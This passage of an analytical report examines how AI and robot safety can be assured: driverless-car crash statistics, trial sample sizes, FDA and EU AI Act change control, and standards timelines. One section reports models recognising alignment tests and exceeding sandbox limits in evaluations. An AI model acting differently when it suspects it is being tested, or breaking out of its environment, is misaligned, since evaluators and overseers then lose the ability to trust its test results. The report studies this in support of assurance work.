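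Their judgements were subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. The two studies also have different weaknesses, so their agreement is worth more than either result alone. The sample is too small for some kinds of crash. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. That result is compatible with cars that are much better than people around cyclists, or much worse. (Waymo's larger data set, with nine such injury crashes against 65 expected, now favours much better.)

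Several limits remain:

- Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.
- The figures combine every software version since 2020. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely combine versions, which is true, but the average does not describe the latest release.
- The comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the company had mapped all of these roads in advance.
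- About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people were there to be hurt.
- The results apply to one company. Its competitors publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Even a few deaths greatly increase the number of miles needed to show that a system is reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars that did not appear to be at fault. The human benchmark counts every death regardless of fault, so these three count too. With three deaths instead of none, Kalra and Paddock's method would require about 710 million miles.

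Almost none of this evidence existed when Waymo opened its service. In 2020, its cars drove about 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a driver. Human drivers there have one serious-injury crash every ten million miles, so a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have had a 93% chance of finishing that year without one. Waymo based its decision to launch on other evidence. It says that it approves each software release under a safety framework and a safety case, and that it uses the fleet's record to check those methods afterwards. In one simulation study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. Such a study doesn't cover mistakes that only software would make, because it starts from crashes that people caused.

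### What two robot trials measured

The humanoid robot in the car-parts factory is no longer far from real products. In November, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

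For a result of 61 in 100, the standard error is the square root of 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 100, or about 0.049. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from about 51% to 71%. This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, but attempts at the same task may succeed or fail together. If the task completely determined the outcome, the 100 episodes would provide only about as much information as ten independent ones for predicting performance on an unfamiliar task, and the interval would run from roughly 31% to 91%.

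Reports of a success rate also need to include the number of attempts. A robot that succeeds 24 times out of 25 and one that succeeds 960 times out of 1,000 both score 96%, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 80% for the first and 95% for the second.

Neither result measures how often a safety function fails. A robot might pack a part perfectly while its elbow hits a worker, and the trial would count this as a success unless someone had also scored collisions. The trials also measure success per part, while safety functions are rated by failures per hour. A robot that handles 20 parts an hour with 96% success fails about once every 75 minutes, whereas a protective stop at SIL 2 must fail less than once in a million hours. A factory can accept the robot's failure rate if a separate stop meets the SIL 2 limit.

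A test score also applies to the whole system tested, not to the model alone. In robot experiments described on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but they completed real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for movement. A maker that changes the controller would therefore need to run new trials, even if it keeps the same model.

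### Right once and right every time

A factory robot does the same job thousands of times, so its maker needs to know how consistent it is as well as how accurate. Kelly and colleagues at Google measured both in 18 AI models using *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some AI model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly. Their average was 86% when the researchers counted an answer only if the model was right across repeated tries and close variants of the question.

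The drop means that many of the models' errors must be intermittent, or depend on details that a person would ignore. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and always got the others right, repeating the questions would leave its score at 97%. If it had a 3% chance of error on every question, it would get all five independent tries at a question right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). The real models probably lie between these extremes, since variants of a question may also differ in difficulty.

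Intermittent errors are worse for an assessor than consistent ones. Testers can find out in an afternoon that a robot never recognises a kneeling worker, and the factory can then guard against the fault. But if the robot misses one kneeling worker in 300, a tester who kneels in front of it twenty times will probably see no failure. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. A robot that uses the same kind of model to find people could well share this weakness, though the exam did not test robots.

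Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide the worst. Safety depends on the worst.

### New conditions and rare cases

A test result is an average over the conditions in the test, and it can change greatly when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose the robot's network misses one person in a million in good light and one in 1,000 in dim light. If 1% of the test takes place in dim light, the network misses about 11 people in a million overall. On a night shift with dim light 30% of the time, the same network misses about 300 in a million, or 27 times as many. If the maker reported the two rates separately, the factory could calculate the overall rate for its own conditions, but only for conditions the maker had thought to separate.

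A system can remain unreliable after its maker fixes every failure seen in testing, because many rare weaknesses can together cause frequent failures. Suppose a robot has 1,000 weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in a million hours. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours. In 3,000 hours of testing, the maker sees around three failures and corrects all three causes. The other 997 remain, so the failure rate falls by only 0.3%.

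Simulation can supply the missing hours. If a worker steps into the robot's path twice an hour, the robot may miss no more than one such encounter in two million to stay within the limit of one failure in a million hours. Six million encounters without a miss would support that claim. A simulator that runs 1,000 ten-second encounters at a time would finish in about 17 hours. Enough computing power therefore removes the obstacle that Butler and Finelli described, at least for behaviour that engineers can simulate. The claim then depends entirely on the assumption about test conditions. If nobody put steam from a leaking pipe into the simulated factory, the maker could run it for a year without learning that the robot cannot see a person through steam. The simulated encounters must also vary as real ones do, which only observation of the real factory can confirm.

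### Models that recognise tests

A general-purpose model can detect signs that it is being tested and may then behave differently, unlike a relief valve, which works the same way whether or not an engineer is watching.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

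Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's own test results for the model. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 exceeded the environment's limits in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. It also found that the model said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

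As with the training that reduced scheming, the fall from 39% to 3.1% may mean that the developers corrected the behaviour, or that the newer model behaves better when it suspects a test.

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 scenarios in a test. If its behaviour in tests matches its behaviour in use, the result supports a failure rate below roughly 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios and an assessor relies only on the other 40, those 40 passes support a failure rate below about 7%. This estimate is pessimistic, because a model that suspects a test does not necessarily act on that suspicion. However, a model can also suspect a test without putting it into words, so the assessor cannot be sure about the 40 either.

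Running more tests would fix an ordinary shortage of data, but it does not fix this problem because the new tests share the same flaw. More realistic tests help, and so does comparing test results with records of actual use. The problem matters much less for narrow components. A network that only estimates distances cannot detect that it is being assessed, and a laser scanner stops the robot the same way during an inspection as on any other day.

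### What each view can still claim

This evidence weakens the position of functional-safety engineers least, because they never proposed to establish software integrity by testing alone. *Design for Validation* supports their approach, stating that engineers should design a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities they cannot determine accurately. Its example of a system that does not follow this principle is the Airbus A320, which the British authorities certified although their head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify its software. The factory robot's separate stop follows the principle, because nobody has to measure how reliable the general-purpose model is. If the maker instead has a trained network decide when to stop the robot, it needs evidence other than testing to claim SIL 2, because it cannot feasibly test an unchanged network for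 three million representative hours.

Ordinary performance tests are useful in technology qualification because practitioners set a target before looking for evidence, and many targets are feasible to test. If a factory wants a robot to pack at least 95% of parts correctly, 59 attempts without an error are enough to show this with 95% confidence. But a robot whose true rate is 96% will make errors, and would need about 1,300 attempts to have even a 50% chance of showing that it exceeds 95%. The maker would have to repeat the tests for the next model.

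An advantage of a safety case over a bare test report is that its author can explain why the test conditions match the factory, and a reviewer can challenge that claim directly. But a safety case cannot create evidence. If a model can recognize that it is being tested, this weakens a trustworthiness argument (that the model would not cause harm) more than a control argument (that safeguards would prevent harm).

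Supporters of management-system standards can have auditors also check whether a developer looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. An audit makes a reported result more credible, but it doesn't add hours of testing.

The evidence most favours those who demand proof, since a proof covers inputs that nobody will ever test, but it doesn't settle the matter. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can show whether formal verification or redundancy works better at such extreme levels of reliability, so the preference for proof also rests on reasoning.

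Withholding a product like a robotaxi until tests establish its safety is harder to defend, because most of the test miles come from deployment. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) said that early release might improve the cars sooner and save lives overall, but that a crash by an unready car might provoke enough anger to end the industry. Teoh and colleagues attribute the end of Uber's and Cruise's programmes to one notorious crash at each company. Waymo expanded gradually, from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, so relatively few people were exposed to the cars while evidence of their safety was limited.

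Gradual release is an option only when an early failure would hurt few people and the operator can stop afterwards. If a model might help someone kill thousands, its developer cannot let failures happen in order to measure how often they occur. Neither tests before release nor a gradual release can supply the missing evidence for such a model, so this is where the case for withholding a model is strongest.

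## Can assurance keep up with a system that changes after deployment?

A developer who releases a system gradually can collect evidence from real use, but may change the system before collecting enough. If the humanoid robot's maker updated its model every month, eighteen robots running day and night would log about 13,000 hours with each version. If no failures occurred, those hours would support a claim of less than one failure in about 4,400 hours. To claim a lower failure rate, the maker would have to show that evidence about earlier versions still applies.

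### Fixed, updated and learning models

A fixed model keeps the same parameters for as long as it is in use. An updated model is one that developers replace with a new version from time to time, and a learning model adjusts its own parameters as it works. These two kinds of change invalidate different safety evidence.

| Model | Example | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
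| Fixed | A network that the maker never retrains | Evidence about conditions of use, once those change | Tests of the model, for conditions like those tested |
| Updated | A new version every three months | Failure rates and capability tests for the old version | Evidence about parts that do not depend on the model, such as a separate stop |
| Learning | A robot that adjusts its grip after each dropped crate | Tests of the model, from the first adjustment onwards | Evidence about independent parts, and about enforced limits on what the model can change |

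A fixed model can become less reliable without changing, for example if the factory buys crates in a colour the model has rarely seen. Letting each robot learn separately adds another difficulty, because eighteen robots then become eighteen different systems and the maker can no longer add their hours together. This supports the restriction in TR 5469's example classification, which allows learning during operation only where the AI cannot affect a safety function.

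### Why a small update can affect unrelated behaviour

Suppose a simple vision model takes two measurements of an object, multiplies one by a trained number *a* and the other by a trained number *b*, and adds the results. It reports an object if the total is at least 2. Both *a* and *b* start at 1.

| Object | Measurements | Total with *a* = 1 | Total with *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark crate | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5: missed | 2: detected |
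| Kneeling worker | −1 and 3 | 2: detected | 1.5: missed |

The developer retrains the model on pictures of dark crates, which raises *a* to 1.5. The model now detects the crate but misses the worker, a change nobody intended. In a large model, the developer cannot tell by inspection which behaviours an update will affect. The only practical check is to retest behaviour that seems unrelated, and this finds only the problems that somebody thought to test for.

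An update to one system can also disrupt another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that uses AI systems from several suppliers. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of the patient's alarms on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its system, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now describes a different group of patients, so the alarm system may perform worse even though it has not changed. Both systems could still pass their own suppliers' tests. DNV's assurance contracts could expose this problem, but only if the suppliers had recorded what the score was supposed to mean.

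### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device usually needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a device that uses AI, this could mean an application for every significant retraining. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise planned changes together with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan and, once the plan is authorised, can make them without applying again.

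The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the August 2025 version keeps them. The example below expands on one from the FDA, a hospital monitor that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable.

| Part | What the manufacturer has to explain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether it is automatic and the same on every device | Retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms |
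| Modification protocol | How to manage data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update | False alarms must fall significantly, while detection of unstable patients stays within a set margin of the original |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Staff may trust the alarm more, but a more selective alarm could miss a patient |

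The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria before retraining. If the new version fails them because of the planned change, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version. Tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed.

The plan has to stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA recommends that it cover only a limited number of specific changes. In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission to add this ability to the device's stated uses, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The FDA will also consider plans for models that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those updates.

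Fibresolve is an authorised device with such a plan. It analyses CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network of a different design, a vision transformer, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 detected the disease in 44.6% of those 83 and version 1 in 41.0%, a difference of three patients. Version 2 correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients and version 1 in 86.6%. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the plan required only that version 2 meet the overall targets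 set for the original device, with results no more than ten percentage points below those of version 1.

The ten-point margin is generous on its own, because a fall of that size from 41% would mean missing almost a quarter of the patients the software now detects. Using the same patients made the comparison fairer, but the data came from registries and trials that recruited between 2005 and 2018, so the test shows little about how well either version works with today's patients and scanners. The team also includes staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA. Still, the case shows that a plan can cover a new architecture if the manufacturer knows enough to specify it in advance.

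Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the plans publicly reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users. Use may be growing, since the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counts 30 plans among 295 clearances in 2025, or about 10%. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers are unknown. One barrier may be that manufacturers cannot predict their next useful change precisely enough to describe it.

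### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems plan changes in advance. A change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment counts as a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment. If another company makes the change, that company takes over the provider's legal duties.

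Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

| Question | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the planned changes? | The FDA | Whoever carries out the conformity assessment, which can be the provider |
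| How detailed must the plan be? | Specific changes, with test methods and acceptance criteria | The Act does not specify |
| Can the system learn in use? | Yes, if the FDA accepts the plan | Yes, within the limits assessed in advance |
| What happens after a significant unplanned change? | The manufacturer usually needs a new submission | The provider needs a new conformity assessment |

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies as uncertain how much detail a provider must give about future changes. This matters because providers have an incentive to describe those changes broadly. As CERRE points out, the scope of the first assessment determines who has to reassess what later. "We will improve the model's accuracy" could cover almost any update, and an assessor who accepted it would have no basis for objecting to the next one. The FDA's requirement that providers specify the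 changes and tests is a better model for a standard.

Changes outside the model can be substantial too. CERRE's examples include giving a system new tools, relaxing its filters or altering how people supervise it. An employer that lowers the cut-off score in a recruitment system may change who gets an interview without altering any code.

The EU approach is harder to apply to general-purpose AI because most general-purpose systems have never had a conformity assessment for a particular use, so there is no approved baseline to compare an update against. It is also too early to know how well the rules for high-risk systems work, because their start has been postponed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in products.

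### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, distinguishes in its roadmap between "learned" AI, which has finished learning, and "learning" AI, which is still learning. It wants separate assurance methods for each. Engineers can assure learned AI during design and validation, before it is accepted for service, according to the passages quoted by Unmanned Airspace. Learning AI systems may adapt in ways that make them perform worse, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile", according to the FAA, as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

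The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a similar limit in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The guidance covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and leaves models that keep learning in service for later.

This is a sensible place to start, because a regulator can at least identify the version it approved. But regulators still need a method for assuring learned AI. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning warns that assurance cannot rely on traditional aviation design methods. The agency proposes to gain experience first on experimental aircraft and small drones, where a failure would have more limited consequences than on a passenger flight.

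The distinction is less clear for a general-purpose model that keeps notes. Suppose the factory robot's trained numbers never change, but it stores workers' instructions and reads them before each task. If a worker tells it to ignore a warning light that is often faulty, the robot may still ignore the light next week when the warning is real. An assessor who checked only the trained numbers would classify the robot as learned, although its behaviour changes with use. The notes need the same controls as an update, such as a limit on what the robot may store and a way to delete stored notes.

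### Detecting a false assumption in operation

A safety case may be wrong from the start, or become wrong when conditions change. UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, uses safety performance indicators to detect this. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance measure, such as the number of crates moved per hour, does not provide this evidence because no safety claim depends on it.

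The factory robot's maker based its stopping calculation on workers approaching at no more than 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the safety case allows for one faster approach in 1,000, and the scanners record 2,500 approaches a week, so the maker should expect two or three faster ones. If the scanners record ten, the assumed rate is probably too low, because a true rate of one in 1,000 would produce ten or more in only about one week in 3,600. Workers may be hurrying because of a new shift pattern, for example. The factory can slow the robot down that week, long before the problem would show up in injury figures.

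Indicators depend on what the system can measure. A scanner that fails to detect a worker cannot record the miss, so the maker would need another source, such as overhead cameras or reports from workers. Indicators also cannot monitor an assumption that nobody wrote down. They are still the most useful of these methods for a fixed model, because they can detect a change in the factory when no update has triggered new tests.

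### A change plan for the factory robot

The FDA does not regulate factory robots, but the robot's maker and assessor could agree on a plan of the same kind. It would cover retraining the present model:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the present model up to four times a year, on recordings from this factory, to reduce dropped crates. Keep its design, sensors, tasks, speed limit and load limit the same. |
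| Modification protocol: data and retraining | Set aside test recordings that nobody uses for training. Include kneeling workers, dim light and every earlier near miss. |
| Modification protocol: tests | Carry 30,000 crates without a drop. Repeat the tests for detecting people, balance and forbidden actions, and compare the results with the approved version and the last one. |
| Modification protocol: installation | Run one robot behind a fence for two weeks before updating the others. Restore the old version if an indicator crosses its threshold. |
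| Impact assessment | The robot should drop fewer crates, but it may move differently near people. The separate stop and the limit on foot height must work with any version. |
| Limits of the plan | Ask for a new assessment if the robot shows a new ability, needs a new sensor or fails a test for a reason the maker cannot correct. |

This plan does not cover the replacement model due in two years, because its description includes only retraining the present design. Adding "or a new design" to the description would not be enough, because the supplier has not finished the model and nobody can yet say what inputs it needs, which actions it can attempt or how it is likely to fail. The tests for forbidden actions are also based on what the present model can do, so the new one could pass them all and still climb onto a press in a way the testers had not considered.

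*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also notes that the FDA's plans do not give manufacturers blanket permission to replace a model. Fibresolve's second network was acceptable because the manufacturer had specified the change in advance. Once the robot's supplier finishes the new model, the maker can study it and ask the assessor to approve it with a plan of its own.

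### Releasing a system in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a few users, watches what happens, and expands access if the results are good. AI developers already do something similar. CERRE describes them sending randomly selected users to a new version and offering "private previews" to chosen customers. The legal position is unclear because the AI Act exempts research before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such testing, but general-purpose models do not appear to have one.

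Releasing updates in stages works well for harms that occur often, show up quickly and are easy to reverse. If an update makes the robot drop twice as many crates, the maker can notice this on one robot and restore the old version. Staged release works much less well for other harms.

Suppose a new version of the robot injures someone about once in every million hours of operation. The maker first runs it on ten robots for 1,000 hours each, which gives about a 1% chance of seeing an injury. The maker then installs it on 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, and about four people a year are injured. The maker could learn very little about this risk from the first stage, because that stage was almost certain to pass without an injury.

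Delayed harm causes a different problem. If the new version's way of walking cracks a knee joint after 18 months, and the maker starts with ten robots and doubles the number every three months, 640 robots will be using that version when the first joints crack. A longer first stage would limit the damage, but the maker would have to choose its length without knowing how long the harm takes to appear.

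If a harm is irreversible and a single failure could kill thousands, even a small trial is too dangerous. Private previews are also poor evidence about misuse, because carefully chosen customers are less likely to attempt it. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot return to a more limited release, because other people will have copies.

Staged release is still useful despite these limits, because it would catch many ordinary faults. But before the first stage begins, a developer should have other reasons to believe that the rare and irreversible harms are unlikely.

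### What recalls reveal about finding faults

Medical devices provide some of the best records of faults in deployed AI. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

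This suggests that many serious faults come to light early, though more than half of the recalls came after the first year. A maker that stopped monitoring after twelve months would not be monitoring when those later recalls occurred. The 60 devices averaged three recalls each, so a single correction was not always enough.

The figures measure the time from authorisation to recall. They do not show how quickly anyone corrected a fault, because the fault may have been present from the start or introduced by a later update. They also over-represent early recalls, because a device authorised in 2024 had not been on the market long enough to have a late one.

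A low rate of product recalls is weak evidence of safety if nobody notices the failures. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance because it is not a reportable event. A model that misses one tumour in 20 when new and one in 15 three years later may never cause an incident that a hospital traces to the software. To find the decline, the hospital has to keep comparing samples of the model's answers with later diagnoses for as long as it uses the model.

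## Can standards be ready before the systems they cover?

A hospital that monitors an AI model for years needs an agreed way to compare the model's answers with later diagnoses. Standards committees write such agreements, but usually take years because experts from many countries and companies have to accept each requirement. A committee that starts from today's models may finish after hospitals have replaced those models.

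### How long the documents have taken

| Document | Start | Position in late 2026 | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, third edition | Second edition published in 2010 | Final vote closed on 13 November 2026 | 16 years |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, requirements for AI in functional safety | TR 5469 published in January 2024, without requirements | Committee draft in October | 2 years 9 months |
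| EN 18286, the EU standard on quality management for AI | Commission's request in May 2023 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October | 3 years 5 months |
| The EU's other harmonised standards for AI | The same request | In development in October | 3 years 5 months |

Drafting took up only part of the 16 years between editions, because engineers could keep using the 2010 edition. Even so, the final stages are slow. The 61508 Association expected a draft for voting in early 2026 and publication about a year later. That year is half the time the factory robot's maker plans to keep its present model.

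The European figures leave out earlier work. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The figure for EN 18286 also includes the wait between publication and citation. CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by 30 July 2026, and the Commission cited it eleven weeks later.

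Advances in AI can make a plan outdated in much less time than any of these documents took to produce. The British research agency ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 and redirected it in November 2025 because general models had improved faster than its then director expected.

A standard needs updating only when changes make its requirements wrong or useless. EN 18286 concerns how a provider runs its organisation, so a new model design hardly affects it. A new design is more likely to affect a standard on how to test a model's accuracy or defend it against attack.

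### What the EU requested and what it has

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission's May 2023 request for these standards covered ten subjects, according to The European Files. Three concern procedures for managing risk, managing quality and assessing conformity. The other seven concern the system itself: its data, logs, accuracy, robustness and security, the information users get about it, and how people supervise it.

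The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to finish their standards for the EU's AI Act. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work was late and would probably finish in 2026. The Commission moved the deadline to August 2025, but the two bodies missed that as well, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) by Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service.

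In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

EN 18286 is the first result, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the presumption of compliance it brings took effect on 14 October. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members for comment in May. Drafts on logging (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, 2026)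 are dated July. Most of the suite now looks unlikely to be ready in the last quarter of 2026. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that CEN and CENELEC expected to deliver several standards only by April 2027.

By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, the ones that change fastest, so none were in preparation. Marcelin notes that the Commission points developers to the code of practice instead, although only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of compliance.

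### Duties that begin with or without standards

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making these start dates depend on when standards and other support are available, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported.

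Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Its reasons for the delay include late standards and late national authorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

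Fixed dates are the better choice because companies supply many of the experts who write standards. If the duties took effect only once the standards were ready, a company could delay its own obligations by drafting slowly. Fixed dates do burden providers who have to comply without a standard or who get one late. If CEN and CENELEC deliver at the end of April 2027 and the Commission takes eleven weeks to cite the documents, a recruitment software company will have between four and five months to adapt.

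A manufacturer can also lose the right to assess its own product if standards are missing. Some EU product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer can use this option for a high-risk AI system only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitutes adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for the system. EN 18286 doesn't meet this condition because it covers quality management, which is a duty of the provider and not one of those technical requirements.

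Further standards depend on the first set. The regulation requires the Commission to request documents that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and the law covering its product at the same time. These documents are supposed to build on harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which do not exist yet.

The dates also matter for older designs, which stay exempt until they change significantly. One unit lawfully sold before the date exempts later units of the same type and model, so a company could launch a recruitment program in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. The exemption spares companies from reassessing products they have already sold, but it gives them a reason to keep an old design when a safer one is available.

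Under the regulation, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery such as the factory robot. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a maker can rely on those written for the AI Act. If the robot's maker replaces its model at the end of 2028, the legal requirements should be in place a few months earlier. But their drafters will not have seen the new model, and the standards on logging or risk management will probably suit it better than any test designed for the old one.

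### How rules tied to a technology age

ETSI, a European standards body, has tied the scope of its standard EN 304 223 to a particular technology. The standard sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems that rely on deep neural networks, including generative AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* reports that the standard has 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. It addresses risks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read.

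ETSI's standard would still apply if a developer replaced today's usual network designs with another kind of deep network. It would also apply if the robot's next model combined a neural network with some new kind of reasoning program, though its requirements might miss attacks on that program. It would not cover a system without deep neural networks, even though the owner would still need to dispose of the system securely and control who can alter it. ETSI could have given the general principles a broader scope and kept the narrow one for attacks specific to neural networks.

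EU legislators tried to avoid this problem with a list of codes for the kinds of AI an assessment body has authority to assess. There are separate codes for rule-based systems, several kinds of machine learning, and generative AI. The last code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes", including AI agents. A technology nobody has invented therefore already has a code, but a manufacturer can learn very little from it about whether the body has examined anything similar. The Commission can add a more precise code without a new law. Parliament and the Council then normally have three months to object, and they can extend this by another three.

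Some laws identify powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model by computation alone, with a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

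A developer with efficient training methods might build a very capable model below the higher threshold. A definition like California's would exclude that model, but the EU's presumption would still cover it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, according to the National Law Review. This should catch a powerful model that falls below the threshold, but the Commission has to notice the model first. The threshold's main advantage is that it requires no testing, and designation loses that advantage.

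A fixed computation threshold covers fewer capable models each year as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations now would take 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. A year later, any developer could train an equally capable model below the EU's threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold each year, but it would then also cover many weak models that were trained inefficiently. High computation is therefore a better reason to examine a model than low computation is to exempt one.

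### Neutral wording and checkable wording

A committee can avoid such problems by leaving the technology out. Technology-neutral requirements last longer, which is one reason for advocating safety cases, but they often give an assessor less to check. Here are four ways a committee might word a requirement for the factory robot:

| Requirement | When it stops applying | What an assessor can do with it |
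|---|---|---|
| The robot is acceptably safe | Never | Very little, until someone defines "acceptably" |
| The robot halts within 0.6 metres of detecting a person | When robots no longer move among people | Measure the distance |
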